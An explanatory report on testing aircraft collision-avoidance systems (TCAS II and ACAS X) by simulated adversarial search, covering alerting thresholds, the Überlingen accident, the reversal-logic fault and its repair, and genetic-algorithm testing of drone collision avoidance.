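# Adversarial search for failures in rule-based collision-avoidance logic

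## Collision-avoidance systems and the ways they can fail

An airborne collision-avoidance system tracks nearby traffic and, when a collision looks likely, tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Large passenger aircraft have carried one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), since the 1990s. Its logic is a long set of handwritten rules, and a fault in such rules may appear only in a rare combination of aircraft movements. Researchers therefore test these systems by adversarial search, in which a program controls another aircraft in a simulator and keeps adjusting that aircraft's movements until the system fails or the program reaches its computing limit. Much of this work concerns a newer family of systems, ACAS X, which takes its advice mainly from tables that a computer optimised in advance.

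The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, places aircraft collision-avoidance systems in the last of three layers of protection. Planners first design airspace and traffic flows so that few conflicts arise. Air traffic controllers then keep aircraft apart by giving instructions to individual flights. The collision-avoidance system matters only when both of the other layers have failed, and it works independently of any equipment on the ground.

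The system usually advises a manoeuvre and the pilots fly it. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that pilots must follow this advice over any conflicting instruction, including a controller's, and that controllers stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they learn that its crew is responding to the advice. However, according to the trade publication The Air Current, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in 2025 that only 65 per cent of pilots comply with advice to climb and 70 per cent with advice to descend.

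Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system under test the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. EUROCONTROL uses "intruder" for any aircraft the system tracks, whether or not it is dangerous, and the word does not imply fault. An encounter is the stretch of flight, usually under a minute or two, in which the two aircraft come close. The closest point of approach means both the moment when they are nearest to each other and the distance between them at that moment.

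During an encounter, pilots may receive two kinds of message. A traffic advisory (TA), spoken as "Traffic, traffic", helps them find the intruder by eye and warns them that an instruction may follow. A resolution advisory (RA) is that instruction, for example "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off". TCAS II gives only vertical RAs. If both aircraft carry a system, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A later switch between climb and descend is called a reversal.

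Simulation studies usually count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) rather than actual collisions. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. This measure lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be a real collision. By that estimate, most of the "collisions" a study reports using this measure are near misses.

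### Hand-written rules and optimised tables

TCAS II projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and alerts when the estimated time to closest approach, called tau, and the projected miss distance both fall below fixed thresholds. Further if-then rules determine the direction and strength of the resolution advisory (RA), and when to strengthen, weaken or reverse it. The rules are so interdependent that a small change can shift collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, as Katz and colleagues describe.

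ACAS X replaces most of this with a table of costs. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, describes an encounter by five numbers: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advisory now in force, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For every combination of these, the table holds the expected cost of each possible advisory, including the option of staying silent. Designers set a high price on a collision and lower ones on issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision, one step at a time, with a rule that can be written as

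C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min C(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is an advisory, and c is its immediate cost. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. The minimum is the cost of the best advisory a′ in each next state. The probabilities account for an intruder that accelerates at random and a pilot who responds late, whereas TCAS II assumes straight flight.

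The heavy computing happens before take-off. An Aerospace America account from around 2017 reported that the lookup table had 4.5 million states and took 10 to 15 minutes to rebuild on a desktop computer. In flight, the avionics look up the penalty for each advisory about once a second, average it over the states that the uncertain sensor data allow, and select the advisory with the lowest average. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) gives an example in which silence has a penalty of 0.8 and levelling off has a penalty of 0.1, so the pilot hears an instruction to level off.

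ACAS X still uses some hand-written rules, which add penalties during flight to handle matters the table leaves out, such as suppressing descents near the ground or coordinating opposite directions with the other aircraft. A failure can therefore come from the table, the assumptions behind it, or the rules around it.

Passenger aircraft today carry TCAS II, which EUROCONTROL counted on at least 25,000 aircraft in April 2025. The current version of its logic is 7.1, though aircraft with older versions may still fly in US airspace. In Europe, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) requires either version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers.

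ACAS Xa was approved years ago, but no airline had it in service as of June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The FAA published its equipment standard in 2020 but had yet to certify a commercial unit when The Air Current reported on it in early 2026. Cam Morast of ACSS, apparently the only major avionics company now building ACAS X equipment, told AIN to expect ACAS Xa between 2035 and 2040, because US rules require it only on entirely new aircraft designs. Congress was then considering bills that could bring the date forward. ACSS plans to certify the drone version, ACAS Xu, in 2027 and the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, around 2029. Adversarial searches of ACAS X therefore examine logic that has flown in trials, including a nine-month evaluation across the United States, but has no record in routine service.

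### Missed collisions, induced collisions and needless alerts

The most obvious failure is a collision that the logic did not prevent. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a statement from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system. The jet carried TCAS II, and its crew received a TA about 19 seconds before impact but no RA, because the system suppresses all RAs below 1,000 feet above the ground and the aircraft met at about 300 feet. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended, and it did meet its specification. Whether such a case counts as a failure depends on the tester's written requirement. A search that ignores the altitude limit would report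 this known weakness in every run. ACAS Xa, which uses optimised tables, has the same altitude limit, so it would not have removed the weakness either.

A system can also cause a collision through its own advice. The closest real example is the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. TCAS II told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to climb and the crew of a Boeing cargo aircraft to descend. A controller, unaware of this advice, had told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew obeyed him, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided. People can disagree about how much of the accident to attribute to the advice and how much to the crew who flew against it. The question is simpler in a simulator, because the tester can run the same encounter with the system on and again with it off. If the aircraft collide in the first run and pass safely in the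 second, the advice induced the collision.

Unnecessary alerts are far more common than either of these failures. Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, told Rosenkrans that more than 80 per cent of TCAS II alerts came when the two aircraft were safely and intentionally apart. Aircraft can safely meet the conditions for an alert when they are on parallel approaches, or when one pilot is keeping clear of the other by eye. These nuisance alerts gradually reduce pilots' trust in the system, and The Air Current mentions studies in which pilots responded more readily to RAs when there were fewer of them. Nuisance alerts can therefore contribute to a later collision by making pilots less likely to follow a valid alert.

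A collision-avoidance system that alerts more readily misses fewer collisions but gives more needless alerts. "We could design a perfectly safe system that just alerted [pilots] all the time", Castle said, and a system that never alerted would have no nuisance alerts. The designer has to choose a point between those extremes because, when the system must decide whether to alert, nobody can tell which of two similar encounters will end in a collision.

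Castle's illustrative weights for ACAS X assign a penalty of 1 to an NMAC and 0.01 to an alert. Ignoring the option of waiting another second, an alert is justified under these weights when it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than one in a hundred. If an alert removes the danger completely, 99 in 100 encounters at this threshold would have ended harmlessly without one. Raising the alert penalty to 0.1 lowers that proportion to nine in ten, but the system then gives no warning in encounters with a risk below one in ten. Better tracking or forecasting can reduce both unnecessary and missed alerts, but for a given quality of forecast, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

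Katz and colleagues plot the best policy for a simplified table with only three actions: climb, descend or no advisory. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, with time left before a collision, the table gives no advisory, because it is not yet clear which aircraft will end up above the other and an early RA might point the wrong way. It also gives no advisory in the last moments before some collisions, when no manoeuvre can prevent them. A search that can start encounters in that second region will find collisions immediately, but they reveal no flaw in the logic. The meaning of a search result therefore depends heavily on the limits on what the intruder may do and where the encounter begins.

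### What a test can ask

Mid-air collisions are too rare for testers to evaluate these systems from accidents alone, so they depend on simulation. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transport aircraft now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Let x stand for everything that varies in a simulated encounter: the starting positions, the intruder's movements, the sensor errors, and the pilot's delay. Let F be the set of all x that lead to a failure.

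In falsification, the tester tries to find out whether the system can fail. Finding any member of F shows that it can, and the tester need not know how common such encounters are. A search that finds none leaves the question open, because a longer or better-designed search might have found one.

To estimate how often the system fails, the tester needs a probability p(x) for each encounter. This comes from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close, fitted to radar data. The US models that preceded ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. The failure rate is the total probability of F under such a model. If it is one in a billion, plain random sampling needs billions of simulated encounters to measure it. In past estimates of this sort, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8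 when one aircraft carries it and about 62 when both do. The larger figure assumes that both crews follow their RAs, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's compliance figures.

Formal methods, which reason mathematically about all possible cases at once, can prove that F, the set of failures, is empty, so that the system can never fail. Such a proof holds only under stated assumptions about how the pilot responds and what the intruder can do, and a real encounter can fall outside them.

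Adversarial search is a form of falsification, though some versions borrow from estimation. Adaptive stress testing (AST), for example, uses reinforcement learning to steer a simulator towards failures, favouring those more likely under p(x). But it still returns individual encounters, not a failure rate. If a search finds forty NMACs, a regulator learns that they can happen, and perhaps how, but cannot tell from that number alone how often to expect one.

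### Real and false intruders

In most of these studies, the intruder is an aircraft physically present in the simulated world, with mass and a limited rate of climb, and the search controls its movements. The danger is that it will hit the ownship, so a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a sensible event to search for.

False data can also cause TCAS II to track an intruder that does not exist. TCAS II detects other aircraft by sending radio interrogations to their transponders. It calculates range from the delay before each reply, reads the altitude in the reply, and estimates bearing from the signal. ACAS X can use more sources, including the positions that aircraft broadcast through ADS-B, but it too must check those broadcasts by interrogation before using them for collision avoidance.

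A collision-avoidance system can also miss a real aircraft. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil although both carried TCAS II. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew's knowledge, so the Boeing's system did not detect it. All 154 people on the Boeing died.

A search involving false intruders should look for alerts rather than NMACs, because nothing can collide with an aircraft that is not there. The RA that follows a false alert moves a real aircraft away from its assigned altitude, perhaps towards other traffic, and reduces pilots' trust in the system. The search can also give a false track any altitude the tracking software will accept, whereas a real aircraft cannot jump a thousand feet in one second.

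## How TCAS decides to alert, and a fault found through accidents

About once a second, TCAS II works through its hand-written rules in a fixed order for each aircraft it tracks. It estimates the intruder's position and speed, projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, and checks whether they will soon come too close. If so, it chooses the RA's direction and then its strength. The FAA's booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) explains the main rules and leaves many special conditions to DO-185B, the technical standard for the equipment. In version 7.0, the rules for reversing an RA had a fault that could leave two aircraft descending together until they collided.

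### From radio replies to a track

TCAS II has one set of constants for surveillance, which determines which aircraft it tracks and how recent the data are, and another for deciding when to alert. According to the FAA booklet, a unit must track aircraft reliably out to 14 nautical miles, in traffic as dense as 24 aircraft within a five-mile radius. It can track up to 30 aircraft at once. If an intruder has a modern (Mode S) transponder, the unit interrogates it every five seconds when it is far away and every second when it is close.

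The unit calculates closing speed from successive ranges and vertical speed from successive altitudes. Vertical speed is hard to estimate because the intruder's transponder reports altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet. Suppose the steps are 100 feet and the intruder climbs at 600 feet a minute, or 10 feet a second. Its reported altitude stays the same for ten seconds and then jumps by 100 feet. Taken literally, these reports mean the intruder flies level for nine seconds and then climbs at 6,000 feet a minute for one.

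According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), TCAS II smooths altitude reports with an alpha-beta tracker. The tracker predicts the next altitude from its current estimates of altitude and vertical speed, then corrects each estimate by a fixed fraction of the error when the report arrives. Small fractions smooth out the steps in reported altitude, but they also make the tracker slow to follow a real manoeuvre. If a level intruder starts descending at 1,500 feet a minute, up to four seconds can pass before an altitude reported in 100-foot steps changes, and the estimated vertical speed needs several more reports to catch up.

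The tracker passes a single best estimate to the alerting rules, whereas ACAS X averages over several possible states. TCAS II makes up for some of the lost information with extra rules. Katz and colleagues note that one of these rules withholds an RA when the intruder's track is very uncertain.

### Tests on time and distance

The main test uses tau, the estimated time to the closest point of approach. With the range r in nautical miles and the closing speed c in knots, tau in seconds is

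τ = 3600 × r / c

Two airliners 8 miles apart and closing at 960 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. Two aircraft 1 mile apart on nearly parallel tracks, closing at 6 knots, have a tau of 600 seconds, but a slight turn by either one could close that mile in a fraction of the time.

The designers therefore added a distance called DMOD, which acts as a safety buffer around ownship. The corrected value, modified tau, roughly measures the time until the intruder enters the buffer. Its usual form is

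modified τ = 3600 × (r² − DMOD²) / (r × c)

and it is zero whenever r is less than or equal to DMOD. At cruising altitudes DMOD is 1.10 miles for an RA. The correction hardly affects the fast encounter, where tau falls from 30 seconds to 29.4. In the slow encounter the intruder is already inside the buffer, so modified tau is zero and the intruder passes the range test immediately. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, where DMOD is 0.55 miles and the time threshold is 25 seconds, the same slow intruder would pass the test at a range of about 0.57 miles. Without the correction, it would come within about 250 feet first.

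A similar calculation gives vertical tau, the time in seconds until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. It is the altitude difference in feet divided by the vertical closing speed in feet a minute, times 60. Vertical tau means little when the aircraft are close in altitude and hardly converging, so TCAS also uses a fixed vertical distance, called ZTHR. In the logic Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, an intruder already within ZTHR vertically passes the altitude test if it is projected to stay within ZTHR around closest approach. An intruder further away vertically passes if it is converging and vertical tau is below the time threshold.

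An intruder must pass both the range test and the altitude test to trigger an RA. The thresholds, set out in the FAA booklet, depend on ownship's altitude. The last column gives ALIM, the vertical separation that an RA should achieve.

| Ownship altitude (feet) | Tau, TA / RA (seconds) | DMOD, TA / RA (nautical miles) | ZTHR, TA / RA (feet) | ALIM (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 / no RA | 0.30 / no RA | 850 / no RA | no RA |
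| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 / 15 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 / 20 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 850 / 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 / 25 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 850 / 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 / 30 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 850 / 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 850 / 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 / 35 | 1.30 / 1.10 | 1,200 / 800 | 700 |

Many unnecessary alerts come from the straight-line projection. Suppose ownship is level at 30,000 feet and an intruder 1,500 feet below is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. Vertical tau is 30 seconds, which is under the 35-second threshold. The intruder's pilot may intend to level off in ten seconds, 1,000 feet below ownship, which is the normal spacing. TCAS II has no information about this intention, so if the intruder also passes the range test, ownship's pilots can receive an RA against an aircraft that would have leveled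 off safely below them.

The FAA booklet attributes a significant number of unnecessary RAs to such fast climbs and descents. US guidance asks pilots to slow their climb or descent to between 500 and 1,500 feet a minute for the last 1,000 feet, but the booklet says most pilots do not. At 1,500 feet a minute, the intruder in this example would have a vertical tau of 60 seconds and cause no RA. Version 7.0 can also briefly delay the RA on a level aircraft, to give the tracker time to detect that the intruder is leveling off.

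Range has a similar weakness, because an intruder that will pass well to one side also gets closer at first. As it draws level, its closing speed falls towards zero, so tau reaches a minimum and starts to rise before the closest point of approach. Version 7.0 added a filter that uses both range and bearing to estimate the horizontal distance at which the aircraft will pass. If that distance is large enough, the filter prevents the RA or ends it early.

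### Choosing a direction and a strength

Once an intruder passes both tests, TCAS II calculates what would happen if ownship climbed and if it descended. It assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react, that the aircraft then accelerates at 0.25 g until it climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute, and that the intruder continues in a straight line.

TCAS II usually selects the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach. However, if the direction that avoids crossing altitudes achieves ALIM, TCAS II selects it even if the crossing direction would give more separation. This preference does not apply when the aircraft are already within 100 feet of each other vertically. If both directions give exactly the same separation, TCAS II selects a descent.

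After choosing a direction, TCAS II tries the advisories available in that direction and selects the weakest one that achieves ALIM. In an example from Katz and colleagues, an aircraft must pass at least 400 feet below an intruder. The candidates, from weakest to strongest, are to limit the climb to 500 feet a minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet a minute, and descend at 2,500 feet a minute.

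Choosing the weakest sufficient RA keeps the aircraft near the altitude the controller assigned. Early studies with radar data suggested that 90 per cent of RAs would need less than 300 feet of vertical movement. According to the FAA booklet, version 6.04a often moved aircraft much further in service, which disrupted air traffic control. Version 7.0 therefore issues a gentler RA first when two TCAS-equipped aircraft are converging vertically but still well apart. This RA limits each aircraft's vertical speed, which fits the crews' likely plan to level off at neighbouring altitudes.

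Version 7.1 makes one exception to the rule of issuing the weakest sufficient advisory. Earlier versions announced vertical speed limits of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet a minute with the words "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some pilots responded by climbing or descending faster. Version 7.1 replaces all of these with "Level off, level off", which is a stronger instruction than the geometry requires but is harder to misunderstand.

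### How a small manoeuvre can change the advice

All these rules compare a number with a threshold, so a slight change in the encounter can abruptly change the advice. Suppose again that an intruder is 1,500 feet below an aircraft in cruise, and that it has passed the range test. If it climbs at 2,500 feet a minute, its vertical tau is 36 seconds and TCAS issues no RA. At 2,600 feet a minute, vertical tau is 34.6 seconds and TCAS issues one. A small change in ownship's altitude can have the same effect. Just below 20,000 feet, the threshold is 30 seconds, so an intruder with a tau of 32 seconds is too far off for an RA. Just above 20,000 feet, the threshold is 35 seconds, so the same intruder meets it.

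The choice of direction is even more sensitive. Suppose ownship is level at 30,000 feet and an intruder 1,000 feet below is climbing, with closest approach 35 seconds away. Under the standard response, ownship can climb or descend about 711 feet in that time.

If the intruder climbs at 1,880 feet a minute, it will end up 97 feet above ownship's present altitude. A climb by ownship then gives 614 feet of separation and a descent gives 808. The climb avoids a crossing and exceeds the required 600 feet (ALIM), so the RA is "Climb". If the intruder climbs at 1,920 feet a minute instead, it will end up 120 feet above. A climb then gives 591 feet, just short of ALIM, so the logic selects the descent, which gives 831 feet. The difference of 40 feet a minute that reverses the RA amounts to 23 feet over 35 seconds, less than the smallest step in the intruder's altitude reports.

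This is a simplified calculation, and the full logic can delay an RA if waiting might avoid a crossing. Both instructions are sound as long as the intruder keeps climbing. But if the crew receives the RA to descend and the intruder then levels off 700 feet below ownship's original altitude, the two aircraft will be at almost the same height at closest approach. Without any RA, they would have passed 700 feet apart. Whether they collide depends on how quickly TCAS II changes its advice.

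### Changing the advice and coordinating two aircraft

TCAS II checks the effect of an RA every second. If the projected separation is too small, it can change a vertical speed limit to "Climb" or "Descend", and then to "Increase climb" or "Increase descent", which require 2,500 feet a minute. For these later instructions, TCAS assumes that the pilot reacts within 2.5 seconds and accelerates the aircraft more strongly. If the aircraft achieve ALIM before closest approach, TCAS weakens the RA to a level-off.

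The rules block "Increase descent" RAs below 1,450 feet, "Descend" RAs below 1,100 feet, and all RAs below 1,000 feet.

The logic evaluates a reversal when the current RA no longer achieves ALIM and the opposite instruction would still take ownship past the intruder on the correct side. The pilot must first cancel the vertical speed already built up, so a reversal in the last few seconds achieves little.

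When two TCAS II units coordinate their RAs, one usually identifies the threat slightly earlier, chooses a direction, and sends a message restricting the other aircraft to the opposite direction. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher Mode S address changes its choice. The address is a 24-bit aircraft identifier, so the priority does not depend on which aircraft is better placed to manoeuvre.

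Versions before 7.0 allowed reversals only against intruders without TCAS. Version 7.0 also allowed them between two equipped aircraft, but only the unit with the lower Mode S address could start one, and changes in the geometry could cause only one reversal per encounter.

When several intruders are threats at once, TCAS II looks for a single RA that separates ownship from all of them. It may combine two limits, such as "do not climb" and "do not descend", for an aircraft with traffic above and below. According to the FAA booklet, the resulting separation may be less than ALIM for some of the intruders.

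An RA against one aircraft can also create a conflict with another that was not yet a threat. Tang, Piera and Guasch give an example with three equipped aircraft in *Coloured Petri Net-based Traffic Collision Avoidance System encounter model for the analysis*. One cruises at 14,500 feet while a second descends towards it from 16,000 feet and a third climbs slowly from 14,800. The RAs for the first two send the cruising aircraft down and the descending one back up, towards the third, with which it had no conflict before. Tang and colleagues consider such cases very rare at present traffic densities. The FAA booklet also calls the possibility remote, but bases this on the early studies that predicted movements of less than 300 feet, a prediction that later experience contradicted.

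### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev and a Boeing collided over Überlingen. They had approached each other at right angles at 36,000 feet, both equipped with version 7 of TCAS II. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a training account of the accident, gives the sequence of events to the second.

At 21:34:42, both crews heard a TA. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. At 21:34:56 the two TCAS units issued RAs, "Climb" to the Tupolev and "Descend" to the Boeing. The Boeing's pilots disconnected the autopilot and descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the RA was to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. At 21:35:03 the controller repeated his instruction.

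As both aircraft continued down, each unit strengthened its advice. The Boeing's crew heard "Increase descent" at 21:35:10, and the Tupolev's crew heard "Increase climb" at 21:35:24. The aircraft collided eight seconds later at 34,890 feet. Neither unit reversed its instruction in the 36 seconds between the first RA and the collision. If the Boeing had received an early reversal to "Climb", the Tupolev's continued descent would have carried the two apart.

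The German accident investigator, the BFU, found two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against its RA. The controller was alone on duty, moving between two workstations about ten feet apart. Maintenance work had shut down his visual conflict warning and the telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him. The Tupolev's flight manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, whereas the Boeing's operator taught its crews to follow the RA. The BFU also criticised the international rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory.

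Almost the same sequence had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a "Climb" RA, while a DC-10 descended as its own RA instructed. The pilots could see each other, and the 747 dived under the DC-10 at the last moment. Nine people on board suffered serious injuries.

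### Why the reversal came too late

In both encounters, one crew flew against its RA. The designers of version 7.0 had introduced reversals between equipped aircraft partly for that situation. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for EUROCONTROL, explains why these reversals often failed. The details of its Überlingen analysis are confidential, but the report states that TCAS II followed its specification and that the reversal logic did not achieve its purpose.

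EUROCONTROL's analysts knew about the fault before the accidents showed how serious it was. Version 7.0 began entering service in late 1999, and in early 2000 a EUROCONTROL monitoring project called EMOTION-7 found simulated encounters in which reversals came late or not at all. The project filed the problem as safety issue SA01 and drafted a repair the same year. A similar problem with unequipped intruders had been identified in version 6.04a as early as 1995.

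The typical SA01 encounter begins with two aircraft at the same altitude. A controller instructs one to descend late in the encounter, and its crew complies despite a "Climb" RA. The other crew follows a "Descend" RA, so both aircraft descend. Chabert identifies three rules in version 7.0 that hindered a timely reversal.

One was the condition that TCAS could reverse a "Descend" RA to "Climb" only if the aircraft was at least 100 feet above the intruder. Two aircraft that descend together from the same altitude can stay within 100 feet of each other vertically until closest approach, so this condition blocked reversals in the encounters that most needed them. In one simulated example, the reversal came two seconds after closest approach, when the vertical separation first exceeded 100 feet.

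The priority rule caused further failures. Only the unit with the lower Mode S address could start a reversal, but the two units could reach different conclusions because each had its own tracking errors. If only the unit with the higher address calculated that a reversal was necessary, neither unit reversed its advisory.

The third obstacle was the assumption that ownship's pilots follow the current RA. When a crew descended against a "Climb" RA, its TCAS unit still calculated the future separation as if the aircraft were about to climb. The RA therefore appeared adequate, with no reason to reverse it.

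A real encounter over Belgium in July 2001 shows the effect. An aircraft cleared to 27,000 feet kept climbing towards another at 28,000 feet. Its pilot then descended against a "Climb" RA while the other aircraft obeyed a "Descend" RA. When Chabert replayed the radar tracks through TCAS version 7.0, the reversals came one second before closest approach, when the aircraft were 108 feet apart vertically.

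EMOTION-7 also found the opposite problem, in which a reversal did harm even though both crews obeyed. In Chabert's simulated example, an aircraft climbs fast past its assigned altitude, towards another in level flight. Its pilot notices the mistake and begins to level off, just as TCAS II instructs him to keep climbing through the other aircraft's altitude. The logic detects the slower climb and reverses the RA to a descent, but by then the pilot has started to climb again as instructed. The aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other, when without the reversal they would have been more than 400 feet apart.

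These two problems require opposite changes to the rules, because reversing sooner helps when a pilot is flying against the RA but harms a pilot who is following it and has not yet had time to change the aircraft's path.

Encounters of this kind were not especially rare. The analysts expected one encounter with a reversal in French airspace every two months, based on about 600,000 flight hours of French radar data. A later estimate put the chance that an aircraft in Europe would experience a late reversal, with the other aircraft flying against its RA, at 4.7 in a million per flight hour, or about once every 210,000 hours. Chabert lists six real cases from 2001 and 2002, including Überlingen, and another over France in 2004.

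### Repairing the rule

The repair drafted in 2000 could detect that ownship was flying against its RA, but under the priority rule this helped only if ownship had the lower Mode S address, which is true in half of all cases. Chabert's team developed a new version, CP112E, which also checks where the two aircraft are heading.

CP112E checks whether the aircraft are within 600 feet of each other vertically and are both climbing, or both descending, at more than 1,000 feet a minute. It then projects their vertical separation at closest approach, using the worst-case value for the intruder's uncertain vertical speed. If the result is below 120 feet in at least two of the last three cycles, the logic considers a reversal. Either aircraft's unit can detect this pattern, whichever crew is disobeying, so the unit with the lower address can usually act. When ownship is clearly flying against its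 RA, CP112E projects ownship's actual path instead of the path the RA calls for.

Other conditions guard against harmful reversals. At least ten seconds must have passed since the first RA, to give the pilots time to follow it, and at least four seconds must remain before closest approach. In one simulated encounter with an unequipped intruder, version 7.0 never reversed the RA, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) resulted. CP112E reversed the RA 20 seconds before closest approach, and the aircraft passed more than 1,000 feet apart.

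Chabert measured the overall benefit by running version 7.0 with and without the change on two encounter models. The result is a risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with TCAS divided by the probability without it. One model, from the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), doesn't represent any real airspace but tests the reversal rules hard. The other uses French and British radar data.

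| Equipment and response | ICAO model, before → after | European model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft equipped, both crews follow their RAs | 1.1% → 1.0% | 2.3% → 2.3% |
| Both aircraft equipped, one crew does not follow its RAs | 11.0% → 7.0% | 19.0% → 16.8% |
| Only ownship equipped | 9.9% → 9.3% | 12.7% → 12.5% |

The gain is largest, as it should be, where one crew ignores its RAs. The reduction there is about 12 per cent in the more realistic European model and 36 per cent in the ICAO model. SA01 encounters, which the change was meant to address, are only a small part of either model, so a tester who relied only on an average over all encounters could miss both the fault and the effect of the repair.

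The team therefore also worked on individual encounters. They took known SA01 cases, made small changes to vertical speed, ground speed or altitude, and kept the variants in which the aircraft passed within 200 feet vertically. To tune the rule to avoid harmful reversals, they followed about 60 simulated encounters through the code one cycle at a time. They also ran the new logic on more than 1,000 encounters from European radar recordings to check for side effects, such as extra RAs.

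Engineers were already searching for failures this way, but they chose starting points from failures they knew about. The search could be thorough near those cases, but it had no systematic way to reach unfamiliar ones. Later studies used an optimiser to vary the encounters and found further simulated collisions in TCAS.

The standard for version 7.1 appeared in June 2008, eight years after EMOTION-7 identified the fault and six years after Überlingen. According to the FAA booklet, version 7.1's new reversal logic detects when two aircraft are in a "vertical chase" with little separation, whether a crew is flying against its RA or an unequipped intruder's manoeuvres are thwarting the RA. The FAA expected the first units to be operating by 2010 or 2011.

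Rules of this kind add new thresholds. Under the conditions in Chabert's draft, an intruder descending at 1,100 feet a minute can trigger the new check on vertical separation, but one descending at 900 feet a minute cannot.

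## Evolving difficult encounters with genetic algorithms

EUROCONTROL's analysts studied the reversal fault in TCAS II by making small changes to known failures. A genetic algorithm automates this procedure and can also start from random encounters, so it doesn't need a known failure.

Between 2014 and 2016, Xueyi Zou, Rob Alexander and John McDermid, at the University of York, used genetic algorithms to test three collision-avoidance methods for drones. Two, Selective Velocity Obstacles (SVO) and ORCA-3D, follow fixed geometric rules. The third, ACAS Xu, takes its advisories mainly from optimised tables. The team did not test TCAS II. Zou's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms* (2016), combines the three studies and adds the fullest comparison of genetic algorithms with other search methods.

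### One encounter through one generation

A genetic algorithm needs each encounter as a list of numbers. For ACAS Xu the list has nine. Two give ownship's ground speed and vertical speed. The other seven describe the intruder at closest approach: how many seconds ahead that moment lies, where the intruder will then be relative to ownship, and how fast and in what direction it will be flying. The program works backwards from there to the intruder's starting point:

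intruder's start = ownship's start + (ownship's velocity × T) + offset at closest approach − (intruder's velocity × T)

Here T is the time to closest approach. The offset is at most 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so nearly every encounter would end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if neither aircraft manoeuvred, and the search wastes no simulations on aircraft that would never have met.

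The ranges in this table are Zou's. The parent and child are invented to show how the method works.

| Number in the list | Range searched | Parent (invented) | Child (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownship ground speed (feet per second) | 169 to 304 | 200 | 200 |
| Ownship vertical speed (feet per second) | −67 to 58 | 20 | 23 |
| Time to closest approach (seconds) | 20 to 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Horizontal offset (feet) | 0 to 500 | 200 | 160 |
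| Direction of offset (degrees) | −180 to 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Vertical offset (feet) | −100 to 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Intruder ground speed (feet per second) | 169 to 304 | 220 | 209 |
| Intruder heading relative to ownship (degrees) | −180 to 180 | 10 | 4 |
| Intruder vertical speed (feet per second) | −67 to 58 | −20 | −20 |

In the parent encounter, the intruder starts about 420 feet behind ownship, 750 feet to one side and 1,050 feet above. It flies slightly faster on almost the same heading and descends while ownship climbs.

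The simulator runs this encounter 100 times, with different random disturbances each time. Both aircraft carry the collision-avoidance logic. Each run scores 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft, or is set to zero if there is an NMAC. The average score over all the runs is the encounter's fitness, which is the objective function of the search. If 30 runs end in an NMAC and d is 99 in each of the other 70, the fitness is (30 × 1 + 70 × 0.01) / 100, or 0.307.

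The algorithm then selects each parent by drawing two encounters at random from the population and keeping the fitter one. If it draws the example and an encounter with a fitness of 0.02, it keeps the example.

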